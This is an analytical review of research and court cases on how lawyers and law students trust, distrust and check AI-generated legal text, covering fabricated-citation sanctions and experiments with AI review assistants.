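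### One document, two labels

Without such a test, a lawyer may judge a draft partly by who or what she thinks wrote it. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, measured how much this matters to legal readers. They wrote two one-page acknowledgements of debt, of about 200 and 250 words, without using AI. Both met the requirements of Czech law.

Thirty-three lawyers and 42 law students each scored both documents from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The researchers labelled one "AI-generated document" and the other "human-crafted document", and swapped the labels for about half the participants.

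| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, lawyers | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| Correctness, students | 4.81 | 4.19 |
| Language quality, lawyers | 4.33 | 3.88 |
| Language quality, students | 4.71 | 4.05 |

Across all participants, 35 gave the document labelled as human-written a higher correctness score, 7 gave the one labelled as AI-written a higher score, and 33 scored them equally. Lawyers seemed less affected by the labels than students, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

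Distrust of text labelled as AI-written can be reasonable. If AI drafts are more likely to contain invented cases, a reader who can't check everything should be warier of them. But this reason hardly applies to a one-page document that relies on a single section of the Czech Civil Code, which a reader can check in a minute, so the lower scores here look like algorithm aversion.

The aversion was mild, though. The lawyers still gave the AI-labelled documents more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. Nobody complained that either document failed to meet the legal requirements, and most objections were about things like wording, structure and missing detail. When asked, 93% said software could fully automate such documents.

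The design may also have exaggerated the effect. Every participant saw both labels, highlighted at the top and bottom of the page, and the questions repeated them, so some may have guessed what the researchers were studying. Nobody had to decide whether to sign or send either document, so the scores measure opinion rather than reliance.

### Law professors who did not know the source

When legal experts don't know who wrote an answer, they may prefer the AI's. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American contract law professors wrote questions like those students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of the questions. The professors wrote short answers, and so did two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous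 answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give to a student.

The 16 professors chose the AI's answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each of them chose it in at least 56% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

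The preference held for questions about policy and hypothetical cases as well as questions about what a case or rule said, which doesn't fit the idea that people accept algorithms only for objective tasks. Longer answers tended to win, but Salinas and colleagues found that length, clarity and other features of the writing explained only part of the AI's advantage.

The professors' preferences don't show how well they checked the answers. A professor might choose a fluent answer with a subtle mistake over a clumsy but correct one, and the researchers did not plant errors to see who would notice. The professors were also self-selected, since only 16 of the 60 who had recently taught from the textbook agreed to take part. Nobody judged the same answers with their sources revealed, so the experiment can't measure how much a label would have changed the choices.

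Even so, if experts prefer AI-written text when they don't know its source, it is hard to attribute much of lawyers' resistance to the text itself. Their other objections are mostly to using the tool, and lawyers can have these even when they think the text is excellent. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* describes a survey of in-house legal professionals in which 57% were concerned about accuracy and invented material, 51% about data security and confidentiality, and 45% about liability.

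### Editing an abstract with and without the label

A lawyer reviewing an AI draft usually knows its source, so it matters whether the label changes how she edits it. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with scientific abstracts in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each, with extracts from the papers alongside, and analysed the work of 297. Some participants received the original human-written abstracts and others received versions written by GPT-4o. Within each group, the researchers told only some participants the source.

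Participants would earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their edited work, so they had a reason to take care. The researchers counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the original abstract into the edited one.

| Abstract written by | Average changes, source not disclosed | Average changes, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 310 | 248 |
| AI | 245 | 211 |

People edited the abstract slightly less when they learned that an AI had written it, though the difference could be due to chance. Learning that a person had written it did reduce editing, perhaps because participants were reluctant to rewrite another researcher's work. These averages give little support to Hazra and colleagues' claim that perceptions of AI authorship drove much of the editing.

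Among participants who said they would use AI for such writing themselves, those who knew that an AI had written the abstract edited it markedly less than those who didn't. This was one of many comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, disclosure could make such people rely on a draft more, while Harasta's results suggest that it makes other readers like the draft less.

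The two experiments are compatible. Giving a document a lower score takes much less effort than editing it for several minutes. Harasta and colleagues also presented the two labels side by side, whereas each person in the editing experiment worked on only one kind of abstract and had no contrasting label to compare it with.

Without the label, participants found the AI abstracts easier to read than the human ones and made about 65 fewer changes to them. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily. They may have noticed weaknesses that the others missed, but the experiment can't confirm this because the abstracts contained no planted errors.

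### Whether distrustful lawyers check more carefully

Surveys suggest that many lawyers distrust AI output and use it anyway. Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm, questioned more than 250 in-house legal professionals in a survey described by Legal Cheek. Only one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 42% had little or no trust in it. Although 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a regulator or court, 62% expected their team to use AI more over the next year.

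ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI* quotes Paragon's advice that legal departments keep testing AI on routine work while strengthening human oversight. Paragon supplies legal staff, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Other companies that sell to lawyers have published similar findings. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026) reports a survey by Factor, a legal services company, in which 83% of more than 200 legal leaders had broad access to AI and about 54% used it often. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports that 94% of 543 British legal professionals had adopted AI, and that 81% felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, which LexisNexis sells. General distrust evidently doesn't stop many lawyers from using AI.

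None of these figures measures how well lawyers review. In the Paragon survey, 67% said they had needed to override or correct AI output, but this group could include a lawyer who corrected one error and missed nine. Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026), another company's survey, has the same limitation. Nearly half of the 850 senior legal professionals surveyed routinely rewrote AI output, but fewer than a quarter felt equipped to evaluate what they might be missing.

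Anyone reporting such surveys can also easily confuse distrusting AI output with checking it. Paragon surveyed 500 legal professionals and business leaders. ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?* reports that 36% had used AI-generated insights that they did not fully trust. Canadian Lawyer's *Human oversight remains key in legal profession's adoption of artificial intelligence* describes the same 36% as using insights that were "not fully validated". A lawyer who distrusts a draft and looks up every case in it fits only the first description, while one who trusts the draft and looks up nothing fits only the second and is more likely to file an invented case.

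The editing experiment provides more direct evidence. When participants did not know the source of the text, their trust in AI had little effect on how much they edited. The researchers also found no reliable sign that trust changed how participants responded to the label. Editing is an imperfect measure of checking, but if distrust made people work harder on AI text, they would probably edit it more.

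In Harasta's experiment, however, suspicion may have helped some readers notice a real error. The researchers had put a grammatical mistake, a repeated pronoun, in the shorter document. All the negative comments about grammar concerned this mistake, and readers made more of them when the document carried the AI label, although the researchers did not test whether the difference was more than chance. A fabricated citation is harder to catch by close reading than a repeated pronoun, because it looks like a real one.

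## Court filings with invented authorities that passed lawyers' review

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had kept defending the cases after their opponents told them that the cases did not exist. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found bad faith, based partly on "conscious avoidance", according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The case made fabricated authorities widely known, and Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote Castel's line that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

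A lawyer with automation bias skips the check because she thinks the tool is probably right, while a lawyer engaged in conscious avoidance skips it even though she suspects the tool may be wrong. Both can file the same brief, so a fake citation doesn't show why it got through. It shows only that nobody looked the case up, or that someone did and filed it anyway.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's two layers of checking

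On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge in a letter.

Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, which included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything." The firm also had a separate process for reviewing legal citations, which should have caught whatever the drafter missed. Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policy had not been followed and that the citation review had also missed the errors. He took responsibility but did not name the people who drafted or reviewed the motion.

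Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) offers the explanation that people take "a slightly lighter red pen" to work a machine has produced, which is close to automation bias. This may be right, but the article also concedes that outsiders don't know how much of the firm's process was automated.

Half of the 42 entries in Dietderich's list of corrections concern five documents other than the motion, and he did not believe that AI had caused any of the errors in those. He also thought that some of the errors in the motion were at least partly manual. The firm's reviewers had therefore missed human mistakes as well. Most of these were small, such as wrong page numbers, and a reviewer might miss them while still noticing an invented quotation. Even so, a review that misses both kinds of error may be weak regardless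 of whether AI wrote the draft.

### Four lawyers who did not check

Judge Sharion Aycock of the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi gave a much fuller account of who did what in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026). Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. Three filings, one from his side and two from the city's, cited six cases that did not exist. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer leading the work and a local lawyer, whom the court's rules require and hold responsible for the conduct of the case.

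| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Check skipped | Knowledge of the AI risk | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lawyer for Withers | Drafted one with an AI drafting tool and signed it | Verified no authorities | Said she did not know that AI could invent cases; Aycock did not believe her | $2,500 |
| Local lawyer for Withers | Discussed the substance of drafts and signed | Did not review the citations | Did not know that her colleague had used AI | $1,000 |
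| Lead lawyer for the city | Drafted two using an AI research tool and signed them | Verified no authorities, although her firm's written policy required it | Most of the legal courses she took in 2025 covered AI | $3,500 |
| Local lawyer for the city | Let the lead lawyer add his signature | Did not read the filings | Did not know that his colleague had used AI | $1,000 |

The two local lawyers relied on a colleague, and neither knew that AI had been involved, so automation bias cannot explain what they did. Aycock described the case as an example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

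The city's lead lawyer is a better candidate. She had used her research tool for about 90 days, and it was built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. Aycock found that she knew this and used it anyway. Her reliance lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity, since she extended it to a job the tool was not made for. But she also stressed to the judge that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Another reason for not checking, then, may be that a lawyer who is already sure of the law regards the citation as a formality. Aycock gave her no credit for being right, and quoted an Alabama judge who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck".

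Withers's lead lawyer had used her drafting tool for about six months, including in other cases. At a hearing on 20 January 2026, she told Aycock that the invented cases had shocked her. In March she filed two more AI-generated documents, in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, containing nonexistent cases and statutes. The forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments abandoned a model after seeing it make modest errors. This lawyer kept using her tool without checking its output, even after its errors had brought her before a judge. She is only one person, but her conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that visible errors reliably drive people away from algorithms.

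After Aycock raised the problem, Withers's local lawyer, by contrast, checked every citation filed for her client since the case had reached Mississippi. She found a fake quotation, several misstatements of law and a second filing that cited one of the invented cases. She could evidently find such errors once she looked, which fits Skitka's conclusion that people mostly fail to look rather than look and disregard what they see.

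### A correction that kept the false law

In January 2026 a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, another dispute about legal fees. He had used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. Five days later the opposing lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented propositions of law.

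He filed a corrected brief the next day. In her order in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found that he had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited the case *Perconti* for the principle that people who run an organisation almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with it. *Perconti* is about the use of company money for personal benefit, and Will found no such principle in it. The partner then wrote to the court that his authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

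The change also made the errors harder to find, because anyone can check a quotation by searching the case for those words but has to read the case to check a paraphrase.

*Leiske* comes closer than *Withers* to automation bias in the strict sense, because the partner had been told that the text was wrong and still kept much of it. Whether it qualifies depends on whether he had read the cases. He may have preferred the AI's account of *Perconti* to the court's if he read the opinion and left the sentence alone, but if he changed the punctuation without reading it, he had again failed to check the source. Will ordered him to explain whether he had personally reviewed the opinions at that point. He also had an ordinary motive for keeping the sentences, because his clients' argument used them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the fake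 cases but kept the statements of law, and the court called it a coverup.

The partner eventually accepted full responsibility and paid $2,500. He had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Will thought sending him on an AI ethics course would be redundant. She did not hold the firm jointly responsible, because it had a written review policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

### Why nobody looked

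Lawyers' explanations are weak evidence because lawyers give them to a judge who is about to decide on a penalty. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted for using AI*, reviewed 23 cases in which lawyers were sanctioned and found common excuses from lawyers hoping to avoid the most severe sanctions. Some explanations are false. According to Vaquill, a Colorado lawyer wrongly blamed an intern. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that AI had produced the errors.

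Under Rule 11, the federal rule on what a lawyer's signature certifies, judges ask whether the lawyer made an objectively reasonable inquiry, so they don't need to determine the psychological cause of the error either. When Aycock wrote that the two lead lawyers had been "blindly relying on technology", she was criticising their conduct, not diagnosing a bias.

Ignorance of the risk now explains very little. Sullivan & Cromwell required training before it gave anyone access to its AI tools, the city's lead lawyer had attended courses, and the partner in *Leiske* helped run his firm's training. Withers's lead lawyer may have been ignorant in 2025, although Aycock doubted it, but she could not have been by March 2026. Skitka's students and the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also made errors after being told about the danger, and lawyers seem no different, even though they could lose their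 licences.

Time pressure probably contributed in some cases. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency filing, though Dietderich did not offer haste as an excuse. In a Delaware federal ruling of November 2026, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. As Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. His lack of time might explain why he missed the invented authorities, but not why his colleagues sent him a brief containing them. None of the explanations that Aycock recounts in *Withers* involves a deadline.

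The records better support the explanation that each person relied on another. Both local lawyers in *Withers* relied on someone else, as did the partner in *Leiske*. Extra signatures did not prevent false citations in *Gentry v. Thompson* (Barbier, 2026) either. A federal judge in Louisiana ordered four defence lawyers to explain a single brief that cited nine nonexistent cases. In Skitka's study, pairs of students likewise missed as many events as students working alone.

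Before language models, a lawyer who cited a case had normally found it somewhere, so a colleague who skipped the lookup might miss a misreading or a wrong page number, but rarely an invented case. When a language model writes the citation, the drafter may never have seen the case. A colleague who doesn't know that AI was used has no reason to check more carefully, and two or more lawyers can sign a brief before anyone has looked up its authorities.

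Over-reliance on AI is hard to separate from plain neglect. The city's local lawyer had previously let his colleague sign for him on filings he had not read. He would presumably have done the same with a brief she had written without AI, though AI made the habit more dangerous.

Automation bias or complacency is a plausible explanation for the people who used the tools themselves, particularly the two lead lawyers in *Withers*, who had been using their tools for months before anyone objected. Distinguishing it from neglect would require knowing whether they looked up citations when a junior colleague had done the research. If they did, they trusted the machine more than a person, but if they never checked anyone's citations, the machine made no difference to their behaviour. The court records establish over-reliance, in that lawyers accepted wrong output and filed it, but they do not contain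 this comparison, so they cannot establish how much of the over-reliance came from the lawyers' attitude to machines.

### What the incident database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database in April 2025 to find out how common such incidents were. It lists court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reported six days earlier that more than 800, or about a third, involved licensed lawyers. Most of the rest involve people representing themselves.

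Lawyers account for a larger share in the United States. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The split was about the same in June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the American total at 1,058.

These shares don't show that lawyers check more carefully than people without legal training, because they don't account for how many AI-assisted documents each group files. A March 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, as summarised in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, found that since generative AI arrived, the number of self-represented cases in federal courts has risen and the parties in them have been producing more filings.

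The number of entries for American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, analysed 114 such cases and warned that the data had become outdated almost immediately. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's count of 239 and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating."

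The problem may have eased since then. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

Other explanations also fit the decline. Decisions come long after filings (the briefs in *Withers* date from November 2025 and the sanctions from June 2026), and Charlotin may still find more decisions from recent months. Errors may also have become harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from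 earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases cited in such a brief are real, so a judge who looks them up will find them.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

Nobody can calculate how often lawyers' review fails, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers reviewed or how many of those reached a court with an uncaught error.

Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. He notes that he does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations or of AI use in filings, and that he includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His count also omits fakes that nobody notices. In *Withers*, all four lawyers first learned of the invented cases in their own filings from Judge Aycock, so apparently neither side had pointed out the other's. *Withers* would not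 have been included if Aycock had not tried to look up the cases.

The number of AI-assisted filings is even less certain. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. This figure has several problems as a denominator. Williams cites it when discussing self-represented litigants, and lawyers may differ. Complaints, which open lawsuits, usually cite far fewer cases than briefs do. The detector looks for AI-written prose, so it might miss lawyers who used AI for research, as the city's lawyer did in *Withers*. A flag also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the complaint, or how carefully.

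Detectors' results also depend heavily on their settings. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. The researchers estimated that in Santa Clara County, about 5% of the complaints lawyers filed in 2024 showed signs of AI help, compared with about a third of those filed in 2026. But on one sample of complaints from that county, changing one threshold raised the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. The researchers used documented hallucination cases to calibrate their estimates and warn against using a detector to accuse an individual filer.

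The 361 entries are consistent with very different rates of faulty AI-assisted filings. Suppose, for illustration, that American lawyers filed a million documents in the period that produced the entries. If 18% were AI-assisted, there would be one entry for about every 500 AI-assisted filings. If 98% were, there would be one for about every 2,700. If 10% were, and courts noticed only one faulty filing in twenty, about one AI-assisted filing in 14 would be faulty.

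Even an exact failure rate would not measure how well lawyers review AI drafts. If 1,000 drafts contain a fabricated authority and lawyers catch 99% of them, ten reach the courts. Ten also reach the courts if only ten drafts contain one and lawyers catch none. Charlotin would find the same number of decisions either way. His database also doesn't include lawyers who remove a fake case before filing, or those who rewrite a sound draft because they don't trust it.

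## Law students checking default judgments and writing memos with AI

Unlike court records, an experiment can measure how many errors reviewers catch as well as how many they miss. Researchers at Stanford ran one on default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued does not respond.

In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff usually have to find the defects in a creditor's papers without an opponent to point them out. They handle as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

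Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of just over 90 requests, the court rejected none on these grounds, although six had major defects. Staff had reviewed the files by hand, so hurried reviewers evidently approve faulty documents even without AI.

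### An assistant that quotes the file

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, it retrieves the most relevant pages from the case file, which averages about 55 pages. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables from those pages, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find in the original documents. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the quoted passages.

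This procedure keeps out invented quotations. The model can still misread a real one, or overlook a page that contradicts it.

The 66 law students first took an 80-minute training session designed with a court attorney. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the creditor had met each of seven requirements. An answer counted as correct if it matched what at least two of three research assistants had independently concluded.

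The students were checking AI recommendations about a creditor's filing, not a draft they would sign themselves. But the task resembles checking a brief, because they had to compare the AI's output with source documents.

The published analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, nearly twice the total analyzed, and the paper does not account for the rest.

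### Fewer needless rejections

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (about 94% compared with 88%) and took 25.9% less time (about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49). Over seven requirements, that is roughly 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8.

Only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in each group involved a defect, so someone who approved everything without opening a file would have had an accuracy of 93.8%, slightly higher than that of the students with the assistant (93.6%). The published rates for each requirement can be used to calculate how many defects each group caught and how many sound items it rejected.

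| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound items rejected without AI | Sound items rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
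| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **89** | **67 (75%)** | **75 (84%)** | **145** | **77** |

The assisted students made 76 fewer errors than students working alone, and 68 of that difference came from rejecting fewer sound items. Students working alone were too strict. This was probably because they searched a long file for the date of the last payment, didn't find it, and concluded that it was missing, while the assistant could point to the page.

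The evidence that the assistant helped students catch defects is much weaker. Six of the eight additional catches came from one requirement, whether the request matched the complaint, and on that requirement the assisted students also wrongly rejected more filings. On the others, the number caught changed by no more than two. The ten-minute limit may also explain some of the difference. Students without the assistant worked more slowly, and the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a student who ran out of time missed any defects she hadn't reached.

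It is hard to predict how the assistant would affect decisions in the court itself, because court staff approve too many default judgments, whereas the unassisted students rejected too many, perhaps because they had a checklist and ten minutes. At their average pace, those students would have needed more than the four minutes that staff spend on a case, while students with the assistant would have needed only slightly more. The assistant might therefore help hurried staff catch more defects than it helped the students catch, or staff might save time by accepting its recommendations unread.

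Court staff also have months of experience with these cases, while the students were new to them. Worledge and colleagues add that people who use the tool for weeks or months may come to over-rely or under-rely on it, which a single session cannot reveal. They plan a year-long study with the court.

### Measuring reliance by comparing students

Schemmer and colleagues' way of measuring reliance requires people to answer before they see the advice. Worledge and colleagues avoided this step by comparing students who used the assistant with students who worked alone on the same case. When a student agreed with the assistant, they counted it as over-reliance if the assistant was wrong and a student working alone was right, and as appropriate reliance if the assistant was right and a student working alone was wrong.

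Appropriate reliance was more common, largely because the assistant was usually right. Its published accuracy implies that it made 106 errors in 1,428 recommendations, compared with 167 for students working alone, so it had fewer chances to mislead students than to correct them. Students also caught most of its errors, unlike the students in Skitka's simulator, who had to steer at the same time.

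The students also under-relied on the assistant. If they caught more than half of its 106 errors, they followed at most 52. They made 91 errors altogether, so they must have rejected at least 39 correct recommendations. That is only about 3% of the more than 1,300 correct recommendations.

Both counts partly reflect ordinary differences between students, not just the assistant's influence, because two students working alone would also disagree about some cases.

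### Whether a reviewer adds accuracy to the AI

Students using the AI assistant made 91 errors, and the assistant alone made 106. The students did better on six of the seven requirements and worse on whether the request matched the complaint. Their overall advantage was about one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues did not establish that it was more than chance. It is also small compared with the disagreement over the right answers. On the date of last payment, the research assistants' individual answers agreed only 88% of the time.

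If the advantage is real, it is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

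| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones has little basis for overruling the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but an update covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with extreme results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents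 searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with small human audits. There had been some sign that the pattern might be changing, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the original's 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

Choi and Schwarcz (2025), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 performed at the level of a mediocre law student when given basic prompts, but with the best prompts it outperformed the average student who had access to GPT-4.

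On this evidence, one would expect the students in the default-judgment experiment to have made the assistant's results worse, since it was more accurate than they were. They may have avoided this because the quoted passages let them check a recommendation without being better than the assistant at finding the answer. For example, a student who would have missed a payment date on page 41 can still see from the quoted passage that the assistant misread it.

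A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more wrong answers than she introduces. If the students corrected 60% of the assistant's errors, or about 64, they must also have overturned about 49 of its correct recommendations (3.7%), since they made 15 fewer errors than it did. With an assistant that was right 99% of the time, the same rates would lower accuracy to about 96%, because there would be few errors to correct and many more correct answers to overturn. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about overruling tools as the tools improve, or they will introduce more errors than they correct.

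That arithmetic applies to yes-or-no decisions, whereas a needless rewrite in a brief usually only wastes time. Reviewing a draft involves both deciding and writing, and the 2024 meta-analysis found better results for writing. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks with a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though the gain by itself could have been due to chance.

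### Memos that started or ended with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), by University of Minnesota law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, reports a randomized trial with about 100 upper-level law students. The professors studied how the stage at which lawyers use AI affects their work. They expected that students who relied on AI to summarize the law would understand it less well afterwards. In Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper describes the trial's four tasks.

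| Task | Time allowed | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo drawing a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

On the first memo, students with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The professors had told them to upload the sources to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions, which was feasible because the sources were only 12 pages long. One of the professors said in a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) that students without AI took 69 of the 75 minutes on average. A commenter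 put the figure for those with AI at about 61 minutes, so they saved time but did not simply paste in an answer.

The same students also wrote better second memos, when nobody had AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a May 2026 interview, Schwarcz attributes this to a better understanding of the law. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's first memo. This fits Schwarcz's explanation, but students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI may have had better notes. The multiple-choice test, which they took without notes, is a cleaner measure of understanding, and early use of AI did not lower comprehension.

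The final task came closest to reviewing AI text under a deadline. Students with weak memos generally improved them with Gemini's help, while students with strong memos often made theirs somewhat worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students, at the end of three hours and with 20 minutes left, accepted changes that subtly blurred their meaning. Schwarcz points out that writers can easily overlook new ambiguity in their own work because they already know what they meant. If Schwarcz is right, the students over-relied on AI in work they knew well, and smoother wording damaged the substance.

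Schwarcz calls this speculation, and part of the pattern may have nothing to do with AI. Some memos score high partly because of a generous grader or a lucky choice of argument, and these tend to score lower the next time even if they are no worse. Weak memos tend to score higher the next time for the same reason. Everyone revised with AI, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the change this explains. The experiment also didn't vary the time limit or how tired the students were, so it can't establish that either caused the decline.

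### Highlighted text, summaries and legal search

The form of AI help can matter as much as whether people get any. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read three legal complaints and answer detailed questions about them. The researchers randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither.

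Students with only the highlighting finished in just under 16 minutes on average, 29.7% less time than students without AI, who took just over 22. Summaries saved no time. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

A student can't learn which state a defendant's address is in from a summary that covers only the defendant's attempt to collect a debt with misleading information, so she still has to read the complaint. Highlighting keeps her reading the complaint itself, but it is less clear why it made her faster. The tool shaded words according to how much they had influenced its summary, and Nielsen and colleagues found evidence against the obvious explanation that the shading pointed to the answers.

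In an earlier study that they describe, two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries against the complaints. The same kind of shading cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. Shading the words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary saved no time. This task is much closer to reviewing an AI draft, but the study involved only two people, and nobody measured how many errors they missed.

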